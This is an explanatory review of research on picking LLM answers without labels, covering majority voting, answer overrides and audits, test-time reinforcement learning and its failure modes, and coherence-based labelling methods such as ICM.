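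Althoubi ran a much larger test, with seven ways of using confidence on eight models and five sets of questions. None of the 280 combinations beat a plain vote by more than chance would explain. The weighted and plain votes chose the same answer 98.5% of the time, and when they differed, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time. In the smaller Qwen3 model, a high probability for the final answer was a sign of a correct answer with reasoning off, but of an error with reasoning on.

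Bahuguna offers an explanation for this kind of signal. The study compared the probability of the answer letter that Qwen2.5-7B wrote with that of the next most likely option. Among answers that disagreed with the most common one, the typical odds were roughly 780 million to one in favour of the letter the model wrote. The reasoning before the letter has apparently almost fixed the choice, so the letter's probability shows what that reasoning concluded but not how good it was.

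Across different questions, Bahuguna found that confidence exceeded odds of about 22,000 to one for 82.0% of correct answers and 76.2% of wrong ones. But a vote chooses between answers to the same question, and in that comparison correct answers passed the threshold 1.4 percentage points less often than wrong ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Confidence seems to help identify the questions a model finds easy, but not the correct answer to a hard one.

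Other signals may identify correct answers better than majority voting does. Bahuguna notes that Taubenfeld and colleagues (2025) tested several measures of confidence and found all of them to be of some use within a single question. Bahuguna also describes a study in which Iwase and colleagues (2026) cut chains of reasoning short and had the model finish them again. Correct chains led back to their original answer more often than incorrect ones for every combination of model and benchmark tested. The reasoning may therefore contain information that would help identify the correct answer, but a majority vote uses only the final answers.

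### Overriding the vote

Any method that sometimes replaces the majority answer will also make mistakes. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) separately count rescues, which replace a wrong answer with a right one, and regressions, which replace a right answer with a wrong one. With R rescues and D regressions in N cases, accuracy changes by (R − D) ÷ N. A method with ten rescues and eight regressions per 100 cases gains as much accuracy as one with two rescues and no regressions, but it discards eight correct answers.

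One study tested three open reasoning models on 150 competition mathematics problems, starting from a majority vote over 16 answers. The vote was right in 78.4% of cases, and at least one of the 16 answers was right in 87.7%. Voting therefore discarded a correct minority answer in about 9% of all cases, or 43% of the cases where the vote was wrong. In the other 57%, none of the 16 answers was right.

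Ma and Zhang overrode a vote only if at least five of eight additional attempts agreed on a different answer. They then tried requiring six, seven and eight to agree. They obtained the attempts in three ways.

Having the same model reason again rarely changed the outcome, as one would expect from repeating a measurement with the same instrument. The new attempts usually confirmed the original vote, and when that vote was wrong, they mostly failed to agree on any answer.

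The results were better when the model wrote programs to solve the problem and a computer ran them. Requiring five programs to agree gave 2.81 rescues and 0.67 regressions per 100 cases, while requiring six gave 2.59 rescues and no regressions. The experiment doesn't show that running code caused the improvement, and a program can still solve the wrong problem. But if the code is right, running it prevents arithmetic mistakes.

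The third source was a different model. A more accurate helper produced up to 9.04 rescues per 100 cases, but none of these combinations clearly beat using that helper alone. With a less accurate helper, regressions outnumbered rescues when the rule required only five or six attempts to agree.

Requiring more attempts to agree made overrides rarer but not consistently more reliable. With the more accurate helpers, 84% of overrides were rescues when seven attempts had to agree, and 54% were when all eight had to. The 54% figure comes from only five different questions, so it may well be due to chance.

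### Auditing the point where the reasoning splits

If the useful information is in the reasoning, a judge could read the competing solutions instead of counting their answers. In *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) built a system that directs the judge to the points where solutions diverge. They tested it on groups of three AI agents that exchange answers over three rounds, rather than on independent samples from one model.

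The system splits each agent's solution into steps and builds a tree by merging steps that mean the same thing. Agents that reason alike share a branch, and the tree forks where their reasoning begins to differ. At each fork, a separate model called the auditor is given the shared steps and the next few steps on each branch. It picks a branch by checking the arithmetic, logic, assumptions and conditions of the problem. In one example, several agents had the same plausible plan for a problem about pizzas. The auditor rejected one branch for mixing up quantities from pizzas of different sizes, and another for adding a person who wasn't in the problem.

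Auditors can also be biased toward the majority, since they see how many agents support each branch. The researchers therefore trained the auditor on forks where one branch led to the known correct answer and another did not, and balanced the examples so that a branch's popularity did not reliably indicate whether it was correct.

The table shows how often each method answered correctly when the majority was right and when only a minority was. GSM8K consists of grade-school problems, and AMC of harder competition problems.

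| Method | GSM8K, majority right | GSM8K, minority right | AMC, majority right | AMC, minority right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| A model judges the full solutions | 89.6% | 6.7% | 83.3% | 72.7% |
| A model solves the problem afresh | 76.9% | 34.7% | 75.0% | 3.6% |
| Auditor | 97.3% | 65.4% | 91.7% | 81.8% |

The auditor recovers most of the correct minority answers but loses a few correct majorities, so its net effect depends on how common each case is. On GSM8K it loses 2.7% of the correct majorities and recovers 65.4% of the correct minorities, so it gains more correct answers than it loses if there is at least one correct minority for every 24 correct majorities. On AMC the break-even point is about one for every ten. Ma and Zhang's models had roughly one for every eight, although the auditor's success rates might not carry over to those models.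 In Yang and colleagues' tests across four kinds of agent group, replacing the vote with the auditor raised accuracy by about 3.2 percentage points on average.

The auditor can choose only among the branches of the tree, so if all the agents make the same mistake, it has no correct branch to choose.

### Looking for evidence against a unanimous answer

When every sample agrees, a system can still search outside the model for evidence that the answer is wrong. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) tried this on multiple-choice medical questions in *Unanimously Wrong*. In the first round, all eight of Qwen3-8B's answers agreed on 59% of the MedQA exam questions, and 100 of those 746 unanimous answers were wrong. On a much harder set of expert-level questions, 79% of the unanimous answers were wrong.

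For each unanimous answer, the model wrote search queries to find evidence against it, and the system retrieved matching medical documents. The model then answered the question eight more times with the documents provided. The researchers told it to take the challenge seriously but to change the answer only if the evidence warranted it. They counted an answer as flipped if the majority no longer supported it.

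Across three sets of questions, unanimous answers flipped 14.0% to 26.5% of the time when they were wrong and 3.3% to 5.5% of the time when they were right. Tests on MedQA suggest that the documents' content is responsible.

| What the model received | Wrong answers that flipped | Right answers that flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Counter-evidence and an instruction to challenge the answer | 14.0% | 4.2% |
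| The same instruction with no documents | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| The same instruction with unrelated documents | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| Counter-evidence and a neutral instruction | 12.0% | 3.6% |

After the challenge, 14 of the 100 wrong answers flipped and 86 did not, while about 27 of the 646 right answers flipped. A wrong answer was thus more than three times as likely to flip as a right one. Adopting the new answer every time would still have been a mistake, because it would have corrected at most 14 answers and spoiled about 27.

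The result also depends on the model. Llama-3.1-8B changed many more of its answers, up to 28.3% of the right ones and 54.2% of the wrong ones.

A flip is still a useful warning, since about a third of the answers that flipped on MedQA were wrong, compared with 13.4% of all unanimous answers. Wang and colleagues therefore use the challenge to decide when the system should decline to answer, along with a measure of how well the eight explanations support one another, because a shared answer with conflicting reasons is suspicious. With the target error rate set at 15%, the system answered 55% of the unanimous MedQA questions and got 9.0% of those wrong.

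In a hospital, the remaining questions would go to a clinician, along with the documents that cast doubt on the answer and a record of any disagreement. The clinician could then consider an alternative that lost the vote, although the researchers have not yet tested whether clinicians find such records useful.

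## What happens when agreement becomes the training reward?

If a majority vote also sets the reward in training, each update makes the losing answers less likely. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the best-known method of this kind, test-time reinforcement learning. It trains a model on the same questions it has to answer, without using the correct answers.

### One update, step by step

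For each question, the method goes through these steps:

1. The model writes 64 answers at a temperature above zero.
2. The software takes the most common answer as the pseudo-label.
3. Each answer earns a reward of 1 if it matches the pseudo-label and 0 if it doesn't.
4. The software subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, which gives each answer a score.
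5. The update makes answers with positive scores more likely and answers with negative scores less likely. The next round draws its samples from the changed model.

Zuo and colleagues use only 32 of the 64 samples for the update to reduce computation, which leaves the scores about the same on average.

Suppose 29 of the 64 samples give the wrong answer A, 22 give the right answer B, and 13 give various other wrong answers. The average reward is 29 ÷ 64, or 0.453, and the standard deviation is 0.498. Each A sample scores (1 − 0.453) ÷ 0.498 = +1.10, and every other sample scores −0.453 ÷ 0.498 = −0.91. The last column shows what the scores would be if the reward were based on the correct answer, B.

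| Answer | Samples | Score when the vote sets the label | Score with the true label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (wrong) | 29 | +1.10 | −0.72 |
| B (right) | 22 | −0.91 | +1.38 |
| Others (wrong) | 13 | −0.91 | −0.72 |

A third of the sampled answers were B, but the update penalizes each one as much as a nonsense answer that appeared once. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same criticism, that the vote discards every path outside the majority regardless of quality.

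The loss compounds over many updates. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) prove in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* that if the same answer keeps winning and each update makes it more likely, its probability approaches 100%. In their model, a complete update multiplies the odds of the winning answer by a fixed factor. With a factor of 2, B's probability falls from 34% to 24% after one update, 2% after five and less than 0.1% after ten. By then, fewer than one in twenty batches of 64 samples would contain a B. Training can reward an answer only if the model produces it, so switching the reward to the true label at that stage would hardly help.

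In *SIMIT*'s anchored model, the loss stopped growing after the first update. Here it keeps growing, because each update starts from the result of the last one. A real update makes only part of the change shown in this example, so the decline takes more steps.

### Why wrong labels can still help

Test-time reinforcement learning often produces large gains. Zuo and colleagues raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition problems from 12.9% to 40.2%. On MATH-500, the model improved almost as fast as a copy trained on the true answers. Single answers from the trained model were also more accurate than a 64-sample vote by the original model.

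The AIME result is surprising because the vote initially picked the right answer to only 37% of those problems. Zuo and colleagues attribute it to what they call "lucky hits". A weak model's wrong answers are scattered, so most of them differ from the pseudo-label even when it is also wrong, and they correctly receive a reward of 0. At the start of training, 92% of the rewards were correct in this sense. In the example with A and B, only the 13 other answers, or 20% of the samples, receive the correct reward.

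Lucky hits can't be the whole explanation. The scores in a group add up to zero, and only samples that match the pseudo-label get positive ones. So when the label is wrong, all the positive scores for that problem go to a wrong answer, no matter how many of the other rewards are correct.

Some of the improvement may come from training on other problems. An experiment by He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on six problems, one at a time, using the model's confidence in its answer as the reward instead of a vote. They chose problems where the sample with the highest reward was usually wrong, yet the model began to solve two other problems it had previously got wrong. Training on a wrong answer can apparently strengthen something that helps across many problems, possibly brevity. In Zuo and colleagues' tests on MATH-500, the average length of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's answers fell from around 2,000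 tokens to under 1,000. The limit was 3,072 tokens, so the trained model may simply have reached it less often.

### Problems that lost their right answers

An average score doesn't show what happened to each problem. Lin and colleagues tracked individual problems while training Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B on four mathematics benchmarks (AIME 2024, AIME 2025, AMC and MATH-500). For each problem, they compared accuracy at the first three checkpoints with accuracy at the last five, and sorted the problems into six groups by outcome. The table shows the results for two of the models on MATH-500.

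| Outcome | Early accuracy | Late accuracy | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stably right | At least 70% | At least 60% | 2.8% | 63.0% |
| Learned | Under 15% | At least 50% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| Degraded | At least 50% | Down by more than 20 points | 53.8% | 13.8% |
| Marginally degraded | 15% to 70% | Down by more than 15 points | 6.4% | 2.0% |
| Marginally stable | 15% to 70% | Up, level or down by at most 15 points | 0.4% | 0.4% |
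| Always wrong | Under 15% | Under 50% | 36.4% | 20.2% |

Across the three models on MATH-500 and AIME 2025, 21.6% of problems degraded and 0.7% were learned, a ratio of about 31 to 1. Nearly four fifths of the degraded problems came from Llama on MATH-500, so the pooled figure mostly reflects that model's results on that benchmark.

The definitions also make learning harder to detect than damage. A problem that improved from 30% to 95% would count as marginally stable, although very few problems were in that class. Because "early" means the first three checkpoints, anything the model learned before then doesn't count as learned.

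On the MATH-500 problems that Llama ended up failing, the right answer won about 58% of the votes at first and almost none by the last third of training. Lin and colleagues call the early period, when the right answer can still win, the "correct-answer extinction window". While the winning answer was still changing often from one step to the next, 41.1% of Llama's samples were right, compared with only 3.3% once it had settled.

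Many of these right answers therefore started out as majority answers. They would have survived if training had only strengthened each problem's initial majority. Chance can flip a close vote, but another possible cause is that all the problems share the same weights, so an update on one also changes the answers to others. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) models two competing effects. As the number of problems increases, each one moves more slowly towards its own majority answer, while a drift common to all of them grows at a rate that doesn't depend on their number. With enough problems, the common drift has the larger effect. This is consistent with He and colleagues' finding that training on a small set of problems avoids collapse. Shared weights can also be protective, since an improvement on one problem may carry over to others.

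Only 0.8% of MATH-500 problems degraded for Qwen3-4B. It was reliably right on 74.4% of them at the start, so the vote mostly rewarded correct answers. Llama could solve almost nothing on AIME 2025, so it had few correct answers to lose. The damage was greatest on problems that a model often got right, but not reliably. All three models are small, with at most about 7 billion weights. A much stronger model would probably be safe on MATH-500, but might still lose right answers to problems it can solve only some of the time. The lost answers were all the model's own samples, not outside evidence.

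### How the average rose while right answers disappeared

Llama's reported accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 43.9% to 52.1%, even though the model got worse on more than half of the problems. Lin and colleagues' general explanation is that gains on problems a model could already solve hide the losses on others, as can happen with voting. This explanation fits Qwen2.5-7B, which ended up stably right on 63% of the problems and improved from 77.2% to 81.0%.

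It doesn't work for Llama, which was stably right on only 2.8% of the problems. Its degraded problems lost 63 percentage points on average, so their average accuracy can't have ended above 37%. Even if every "always wrong" problem finished just under the 50% limit for that class, Llama's overall accuracy could not have ended above about 45%. The 52.1% must therefore come from an earlier checkpoint or a different way of measuring. Lin and colleagues don't say which checkpoint they scored. An earlier one is plausible, because accuracy under this kind of reward tends to rise and then fall. If so, both figures are right, and the average had dropped by the time they counted the losses.

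Other groups got better results from the same model on the same benchmark. Zuo and colleagues reported 61.6% after 10 passes through the problems, while Lin and colleagues trained for 30. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, measured 57.4% at the end of training. In the runs they traced, Llama kept solving about 90% of the MATH-500 problems that its initial vote got right. Losing more than half of the problems is therefore not inevitable for this model, and probably depends on how long and how aggressively researchers train it.

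### Agreement that keeps rising as accuracy falls

He and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen3-1.7B on about 17,000 mathematics problems, rewarding one for matching the vote and the other for matching the true answer. At first the copy trained on votes did at least as well as the other on three benchmarks. Later its agreement with the vote kept rising while its accuracy fell. The researchers varied the temperature, the batch size, the number of samples and the strength of the pull towards the original model, but nearly every setting eventually failed. Even the most stable one collapsed after about 1,000 steps. This controlled comparison is good evidence that the vote reward caused the decline, but it measures average accuracy and doesn't show how many right answers were lost on individual problems.

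Wang and colleagues recorded an extreme case in which Qwen2.5-1.5B trained on AIME 2025 until nearly 100% of its samples for each problem agreed, while its accuracy fell from 0.8% to zero. That drop is small, but the model had become almost perfectly consistent on problems it could not solve. The same model's accuracy fell much further, from 39.5% to 10.9%, on a set of mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro.

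These failures were in the minority. Wang and colleagues tested five models on six benchmarks and scored each one at the end of training, so that a temporary peak would not count. Training on plain votes improved the model in 23 of the 30 runs, made it worse in four, and collapsed in the other three.

Wang and colleagues distinguish pseudo-labels that are wrong because of an unlucky draw from those that are wrong because the model's most probable answer is wrong. More samples can fix only the first kind. They conclude that a system generally needs outside information to tell a confident wrong majority from a confident right one.

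### Repairs that use only the model's own answers

Lin and colleagues' simplest repair gives a small reward to frequent minority answers. An answer qualifies if at least 8 of the 32 training samples give it and the winning answer has been changing from step to step. In the earlier example, B would have about 11 of the 32 samples and qualify. Any wrong answer with as many samples would also qualify, so when the majority is right, the repair rewards a common mistake. Raising the minority reward above its default share lowered accuracy, probably for this reason.

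TTRL-Guard, the researchers' full method, also shrinks the rewards while the winning answer is unstable and skips most updates on problems where one answer has become dominant again after a contest. For Llama on MATH-500, it cut the share of degraded problems from 53.8% to 24.0% and raised the share of stably right ones from 2.8% to 32.0%. The share of problems that were always wrong hardly changed, from 36.4% to 35.2%. TTRL-Guard therefore mainly protects right answers that the model already gives often, and rarely helps it find new ones.

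Another option is to withhold the reward when the vote is weak. The method in *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) rewards the winning answer only if it passes a strict test of consensus, and uses negative labels to rule out other answers. Answer A, with 45% of the samples, would fail any test that required a majority, so the update would not reinforce it. But a wrong answer would still pass if nearly every sample gave it. Negative labels are also risky because a rare answer is sometimes correct.

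Wang and colleagues update the model more cautiously after close votes. When all of a problem's samples first agree, they also save those solutions and train on them again if a later vote contradicts them. Removing this replay lowered Llama's accuracy on MATH-500 from 58.4% to 56.3%. The full method still collapsed on AIME 2025 with both Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama, as one would expect when the majority answer is nearly always wrong.

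One further repair also uses the reasoning behind each answer. Mehrish and Vascon (2026), in *CoRE*, link solutions that reach the same answer, and make the link stronger if their wording is similar and the model was confident in both. The best-connected group sets the label, so a tightly connected minority can beat a larger but looser majority. If confidence is equal, a right group of n solutions beats a wrong group of m when

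average link in the right group > (m − 1) ÷ (n − 1) × average link in the wrong group

The 22 B samples would need links a third stronger to beat the 29 A samples (28 ÷ 21 = 1.33). Eight right solutions would need links 3.3 times as strong to beat 24 wrong ones, which is unlikely from similar wording alone. Greater confidence in the right solutions reduces the link strength they need. With the confidence gap that Mehrish and Vascon observed, the eight could win with links slightly weaker than those of the 24.

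This method improved accuracy by an average of 21.7 points across 42 combinations of model and benchmark, compared with 20.4 for plain voting. The gain over voting was larger on some hard problems, reaching 6.2 points for Qwen2.5-7B on the most difficult part of MATH-500, but Qwen3-8B did 3.9 points worse on AIME. The method can also backfire if the model is more confident in its wrong answers, which is a real danger because confidence poorly separated right answers from wrong ones in Bahuguna's tests.

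### Checking answers with a tool

*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026) adds information from outside the model. A second model turns each solution into a short program, and a computer runs it. If the output matches the solution's answer, that solution gets extra votes, typically five instead of one. Suppose ten of the 22 B samples pass this check and four of the 29 A samples do. B then has 12 + 50 = 62 votes and A has 25 + 20 = 45, so training rewards B, the right answer.

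The second model may write a program that misrepresents the solution, and its verdicts were right only about three quarters of the time. Liao and colleagues therefore let unverified solutions keep one vote each. Discarding those solutions worked less well, because it also removed correct answers whose checks had failed.

Tool checking beat plain voting in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. The largest relative gain was on AIME 2024, where Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 20.8% with tool checking and 15.8% with plain voting. That benchmark has only 30 problems, so the difference is one and a half problems.

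Three of the research groups tested Llama-3.2-3B on AIME 2024, AMC and MATH-500, so their results can be roughly compared. The table shows the model's average accuracy across the three benchmarks.

| Repair | Outside information? | Before training | Plain voting | With the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small rewards for frequent minority answers (Lin and colleagues) | No | 23.1% | 32.2% | 36.5% |
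| Skipping risky updates (Lin and colleagues) | No | 23.1% | 32.2% | 35.5% |
| TTRL-Guard (Lin and colleagues) | No | 23.1% | 32.2% | 37.9% |
| Caution after close votes, with replay (Wang and colleagues) | No | 22.1% | 33.5% | 36.6% |
| Checking with code (Liao and colleagues) | Yes | 23.1% | 35.4% | 38.2% |

On these benchmarks, outside information shows no clear advantage. The groups' results for plain voting differ by up to 3.2 points, about as much as some of the repairs gain, so the repairs' ranking could easily change if one group tested them all.

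The advantage is much clearer on logic puzzles that Liao and colleagues also tried. In each puzzle, two characters make statements, and the model must work out which always tells the truth and which always lies. Training on plain votes lowered a small Qwen model's accuracy from 52.1% to 48.6%, while training with a logic solver as the checker raised it to 78.5%. The solver works out the answer from the characters' statements, so the check is almost as good as an answer key if the second model translates them correctly.

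The results also depend on which model uses the tool. When Liao and colleagues let the model being trained run code itself and rewarded agreement among the results, it did worse than with ordinary voting. They blame the model's coding mistakes, which mixed with its reasoning mistakes. Because the reward still came from a vote, the model could be rewarded for a coding mistake that many samples shared.

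Mathematics and logic puzzles suit all of these methods unusually well. He et al. point out that even plain voting needs answers that software can extract and compare, which many other tasks don't have.

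## Do labels chosen for coherence match the truth?

Wen and colleagues introduced Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM) in June 2025. Unlike majority voting, which compares a model's answers to a single question, ICM compares its answers to many different questions to find mutually predictable true-or-false labels. Developers then train a model on these labels as if they were correct.

### How the search chooses labels

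The score for a set of labels D is

U(D) = α × P(D) − I(D)

P(D) is the set's mutual predictability. For each item, the model receives all the other items with their labels and assigns a probability to this item's label. P(D) is the sum of the logarithms of those probabilities, so it reaches its maximum of zero when the model gives every label a probability of 1. I(D) counts contradictions, such as marking two different answers to one maths problem as correct. The weight α normally starts at 50.

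Trying every possible set of labels would take far too long, so the search builds one up:

1. It gives random labels to a few items, typically eight.
2. It picks another item, or returns to an earlier one, and proposes whichever label the model finds more likely given the other labels.
3. If the new label contradicts an existing one, it tries every consistent combination of labels for the two items and picks the one with the highest score.
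4. It accepts the change if the total score rises. If the score falls, it usually rejects the change, and it becomes stricter as the search goes on.

A high score means that the labels seem to follow a single concept. In one of Wen and colleagues' examples, the model labels two claims as true or false: that honesty is more harmless than lying, and that writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on its tests. Marking both true scores well because each label makes the other more likely.

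### Labels nearly as good as correct ones

Wen and colleagues used the labels to train or prompt Llama models, then tested the models on new items. The models judged whether answers to questions about common misconceptions were true (TruthfulQA), whether solutions to school maths problems were correct (GSM8K), which of two blog posts a man wrote, and which of two replies was more helpful and harmless (Alpaca).

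| Task | ICM's labels | Reference labels | GPT-4o's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct labels) | 81.9% |
| GSM8K | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct labels) | 75.1% |
| Author's gender | 79.7% | 80.5% (correct labels) | 77.0% |
| Alpaca | 68.0% | 65.5% (one person's label per item) | 65.2% |

The TruthfulQA result is especially relevant, because many people get these questions wrong. Labels that simply followed popular belief would have done badly.

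On the blog posts, human annotators were right 60% of the time and the model 80%. The humans' labels were perfectly consistent, since nobody labeled both post A and post B as the man's. On the items meant for training, those consistent labels were right 53.8% of the time, barely above the 50% expected from guessing.

Wen and colleagues also trained an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet without human labels. They used a faster version of ICM to label 5,000 pairs of replies. They then trained a reward model, which scores replies, on these labels and used it to train the assistant by reinforcement learning. They trained a second assistant the same way, but with Anthropic's production-quality human labels. A separate reward model, based on Claude 4 Opus, gave the two assistants similar scores on average. The one trained without human labels did better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics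 and code. In *Unsupervised Elicitation*, a blog post about the project, Wen, Ankner and colleagues report that an assistant built from the smaller Haiku 3.5 base model outperformed its human-supervised counterpart.

When Wen and colleagues tested the Sonnet reward models directly, the one trained on 5,000 human labels did better on average. It scored 66% on two hard test sets where most of the other reward models were close to chance. The human labels apparently contained information that the base model could not supply.

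ICM also depends on the model already having the right concept. To show this, Wen and colleagues built pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. The model had no way to guess this preference, and ICM did no better than chance.

### Trouble reproducing the results

In *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues ran the published code with the original settings. The accuracy of the Alpaca labels rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the search had labelled all 256 items. Other researchers told them of similar problems.

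They also point out that the correct labels leak into the TruthfulQA test through its rule against contradictions, which requires two answers to the same question to get the same label if both are true or both are false. One question, for example, is about the biggest European city that doesn't host a national government. If the model labels London as wrong, the rule requires it to label Rome and Moscow as wrong too. The leak probably doesn't fully explain ICM's success, since removing the rule made the TruthfulQA results only moderately worse.

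A much simpler method did nearly as well as ICM. The model labels some items, software removes the contradictions, and the model uses the remaining labelled items as examples when it labels the next batch. With about 2,000 training items, fine-tuning on these labels closed 91% to 99% of the gap between an untrained model and one trained on correct labels. With about 30,000 items, correct labels raised accuracy by roughly another ten points, while the self-labelling methods mostly gained nothing or collapsed. Shrivastava and colleagues suggest that larger training runs teach the model something new, which its own labels can't do. A true exception that the model doesn't know about is an example of such new information.

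### What happens to a true exception

On TruthfulQA's 1,000 test items, a model could get 15 true exceptions wrong and lose only 1.5 points of accuracy.

Wen and colleagues don't report results for exceptions separately, but the steps of the search show how it would treat one. The probabilities below are invented for illustration. Suppose a maths solution is correct but unusual, and the model, given all the other labels, assigns a probability of 0.1 to "correct" and 0.9 to "incorrect". Choosing the true label instead of the false one lowers mutual predictability by ln 0.9 − ln 0.1, or about 2.2. With α at 50, this takes about 110 points off the total score, while a contradictory pair takes off only two. The true label may also make other labels harder to predict. If the probabilities of 100 similar labels each fell from 0.90 to 0.89, mutual predictability would drop by another 1.1.

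The search never considers the true label here, because it proposes only the more likely one. Even if it proposed labels at random, it would accept the true label only about once in 59,000 tries at the start, when it is most likely to accept a lower score.

A contradiction between labels can make the search reconsider them. For GSM8K, Wen and colleagues state the rule that two different answers can't both be correct. Marking a correct solution as incorrect never breaks this rule, so the rule doesn't prevent that error. Shrivastava and colleagues describe a stricter rule, which also requires two solutions with the same final answer to get the same label. If a second solution reaches the same answer as the first by a familiar method, the search must mark both correct or both incorrect, and it favors the more probable pair of labels. The table omits any effect that one label has on the other.

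| Labels for the two solutions | Familiar solution has a 0.95 probability of being correct | Familiar solution has a 0.85 probability of being correct |
|---|---|---|
| Both correct (the truth) | 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095 | 0.1 × 0.85 = 0.085 |
| Both incorrect | 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045 | 0.9 × 0.15 = 0.135 |

At 0.95, the familiar solution leads the search to mark the unusual one as correct too. At 0.85, the search marks both correct solutions as incorrect, so the stricter rule makes the labels worse. The break-even point is 0.9.

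An exception is less likely to be mislabeled if the model already gives its true label a probability above 50%. The search then proposes that label and re-examines any existing labels that contradict it before accepting or rejecting the proposal. A correct label can therefore survive even if it contradicts several wrong ones.

Many exceptions, such as a single odd measurement, don't contradict any other item under rules this simple. ICM also can't hold an item in abeyance, because it can only label it true or false.

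Wen and colleagues compared ICM's labels with a set that was equally accurate but had its errors placed at random. Models did worse with the random-error set, so ICM's mistakes are not random. The researchers suspect that ICM's labels better fit the model's own understanding of the task, which would make the mistakes a systematic bias.

### Coherence as a short description

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of why methods like ICM work. It defines the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of the probability that a model, called the prior, gives to the whole set. With the sign reversed, coherence is the number of bits needed to record the answers in a code that gives short names to whatever the prior expects, so the most coherent answers have the shortest description.

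In their example, a model is asked which sauce people use on burgers and which on fries. The model estimates that 30% of people use mayonnaise on both, and that the other 70% divide equally among four combinations without mayonnaise, at 17.5% each. For each food on its own, mayonnaise has 30% and the two other options have 35% each. But mayonnaise on both is the most probable combination, and it takes 1.7 bits to describe, compared with 2.5 for each of the others. Coherence can therefore favour a combination of answers even when each answer is less probable than its alternatives.

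ICM scores labels slightly differently, predicting each one from all the others instead of adding them one at a time. Suppose a model assigns a 99% probability to two claims both being false and 1% to both being true. Each label then predicts the other perfectly, so both options get the maximum score for mutual predictability. Under Qiu and colleagues' definition, by contrast, "both true" takes 6.6 bits to describe and "both false" takes almost none. With only two claims, mutual predictability therefore has the weakness the isolation objection describes, because it ignores how plausible the two labels were together to begin with.

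Philosophers have had a similar debate about reflective equilibrium, a method that John Rawls introduced in 1971. A person compares general principles with judgements about particular cases, and revises either until they fit together. Some philosophers let principles and judgements support each other, while others worry that this is circular. Qiu and colleagues see coherence optimisation as a formal version of the method, and argue that it can overturn a widely held view. They suggest, for example, that people came to see slavery as wrong because it was inconsistent with the principle of innate human rights.

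### What the theory proves

The main theorems assume that somebody has supplied correct labels for a random sample of N questions. Let L be the description length, in bits, of a full set of answers. With probability 1 − δ, the set's accuracy on the labelled questions differs from its accuracy on all the questions by at most

√((2L + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) ÷ 2N)

If L is 100 bits, N is 10,000 and δ is 0.05, the difference is at most about 10 percentage points. Qiu and colleagues subtract this limit, as a penalty, from the accuracy on the labelled questions and choose the answers with the highest result.

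According to a second theorem, the guaranteed minimum accuracy is highest when the prior is as close as possible to the process that generates the correct answers. Qiu and colleagues argue that a pretrained model is the best available approximation of that process. They acknowledge that the guarantee covers only the worst case, that another method might do better on typical problems, and that they have not run that comparison.

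ICM uses no labels for the task. Qiu and colleagues conjecture that maximising coherence alone can give the same result as their full method, because the prior already reflects a great deal of training data. They argue for this informally but do not prove it.

The theory also addresses the objection that conspiracy theories can be coherent. A false story usually contradicts much of what the model learned in pre-training, so it takes more bits to describe. But this argument holds only if the correct answers have a shorter description than an average set of answers drawn from the prior. Otherwise the theory guarantees nothing, and the method may produce answers that are coherent but false.

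### What the theory implies for rare truths

That condition concerns the whole set of answers, so it can hold even when some correct answers are very unlikely under the prior. For example, the true label for the unusual maths solution takes log₂(0.9 ÷ 0.1), or about 3.2, more bits to describe than the false one.

Suppose a person has checked the solution and labelled it correct. In the example with 10,000 labels and 100 bits, accepting that label raises accuracy on the labelled questions by 0.01 percentage points but raises the penalty by 0.155 points, about 15 times as much. The method would therefore reject the label, even though it is correct.

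Labelling more of the other questions wouldn't help. The formula implies that a single labelled exception survives only if encoding it takes fewer extra bits than the sum of the penalties with and without it. The guarantee is meaningful only when the penalty is below 1 (100 percentage points), so an exception that takes two or more extra bits is always lost. An exception takes two extra bits when the false label is four times as likely as the true one under the prior.

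The method is more likely to keep exceptions that follow a pattern. If 50 labelled exceptions share a pattern that takes only five extra bits to describe, accepting them all raises accuracy by 0.5 points and the penalty by 0.24, so the method would keep them. Similarly, ECHO can accept an observation it had rejected once a new hypothesis explains it.

Qiu and colleagues present the formula as a worst-case guarantee, and their experiments maximise coherence without the labelled term. An isolated exception then has even less support, because no label counts towards keeping it.

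### Coherence in practice

In one of those experiments, a Llama model with one billion weights repeatedly answered 100 GSM8K problems, using its own answers to some of them as examples for the others. Its accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6% over 40 rounds. Peak accuracy averaged 45.9% across runs and typically came about halfway through, but finding the peak requires knowing the correct answers. Accuracy on new problems also rose, from about 30% to 40%.

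Coherence also helped to expose false solutions. GPT-5 wrote honest and deliberately deceptive solutions to groups of related maths problems, and a model with only 0.6 billion weights judged them. The small model gave the deceptive solutions higher probability when it scored them one at a time, but the honest ones made one another more predictable. Qiu and colleagues suggest that deceptive solutions fit less well with related work because they have to avoid certain true statements. They note that the same signal might not catch naturally occurring mistakes or lies.

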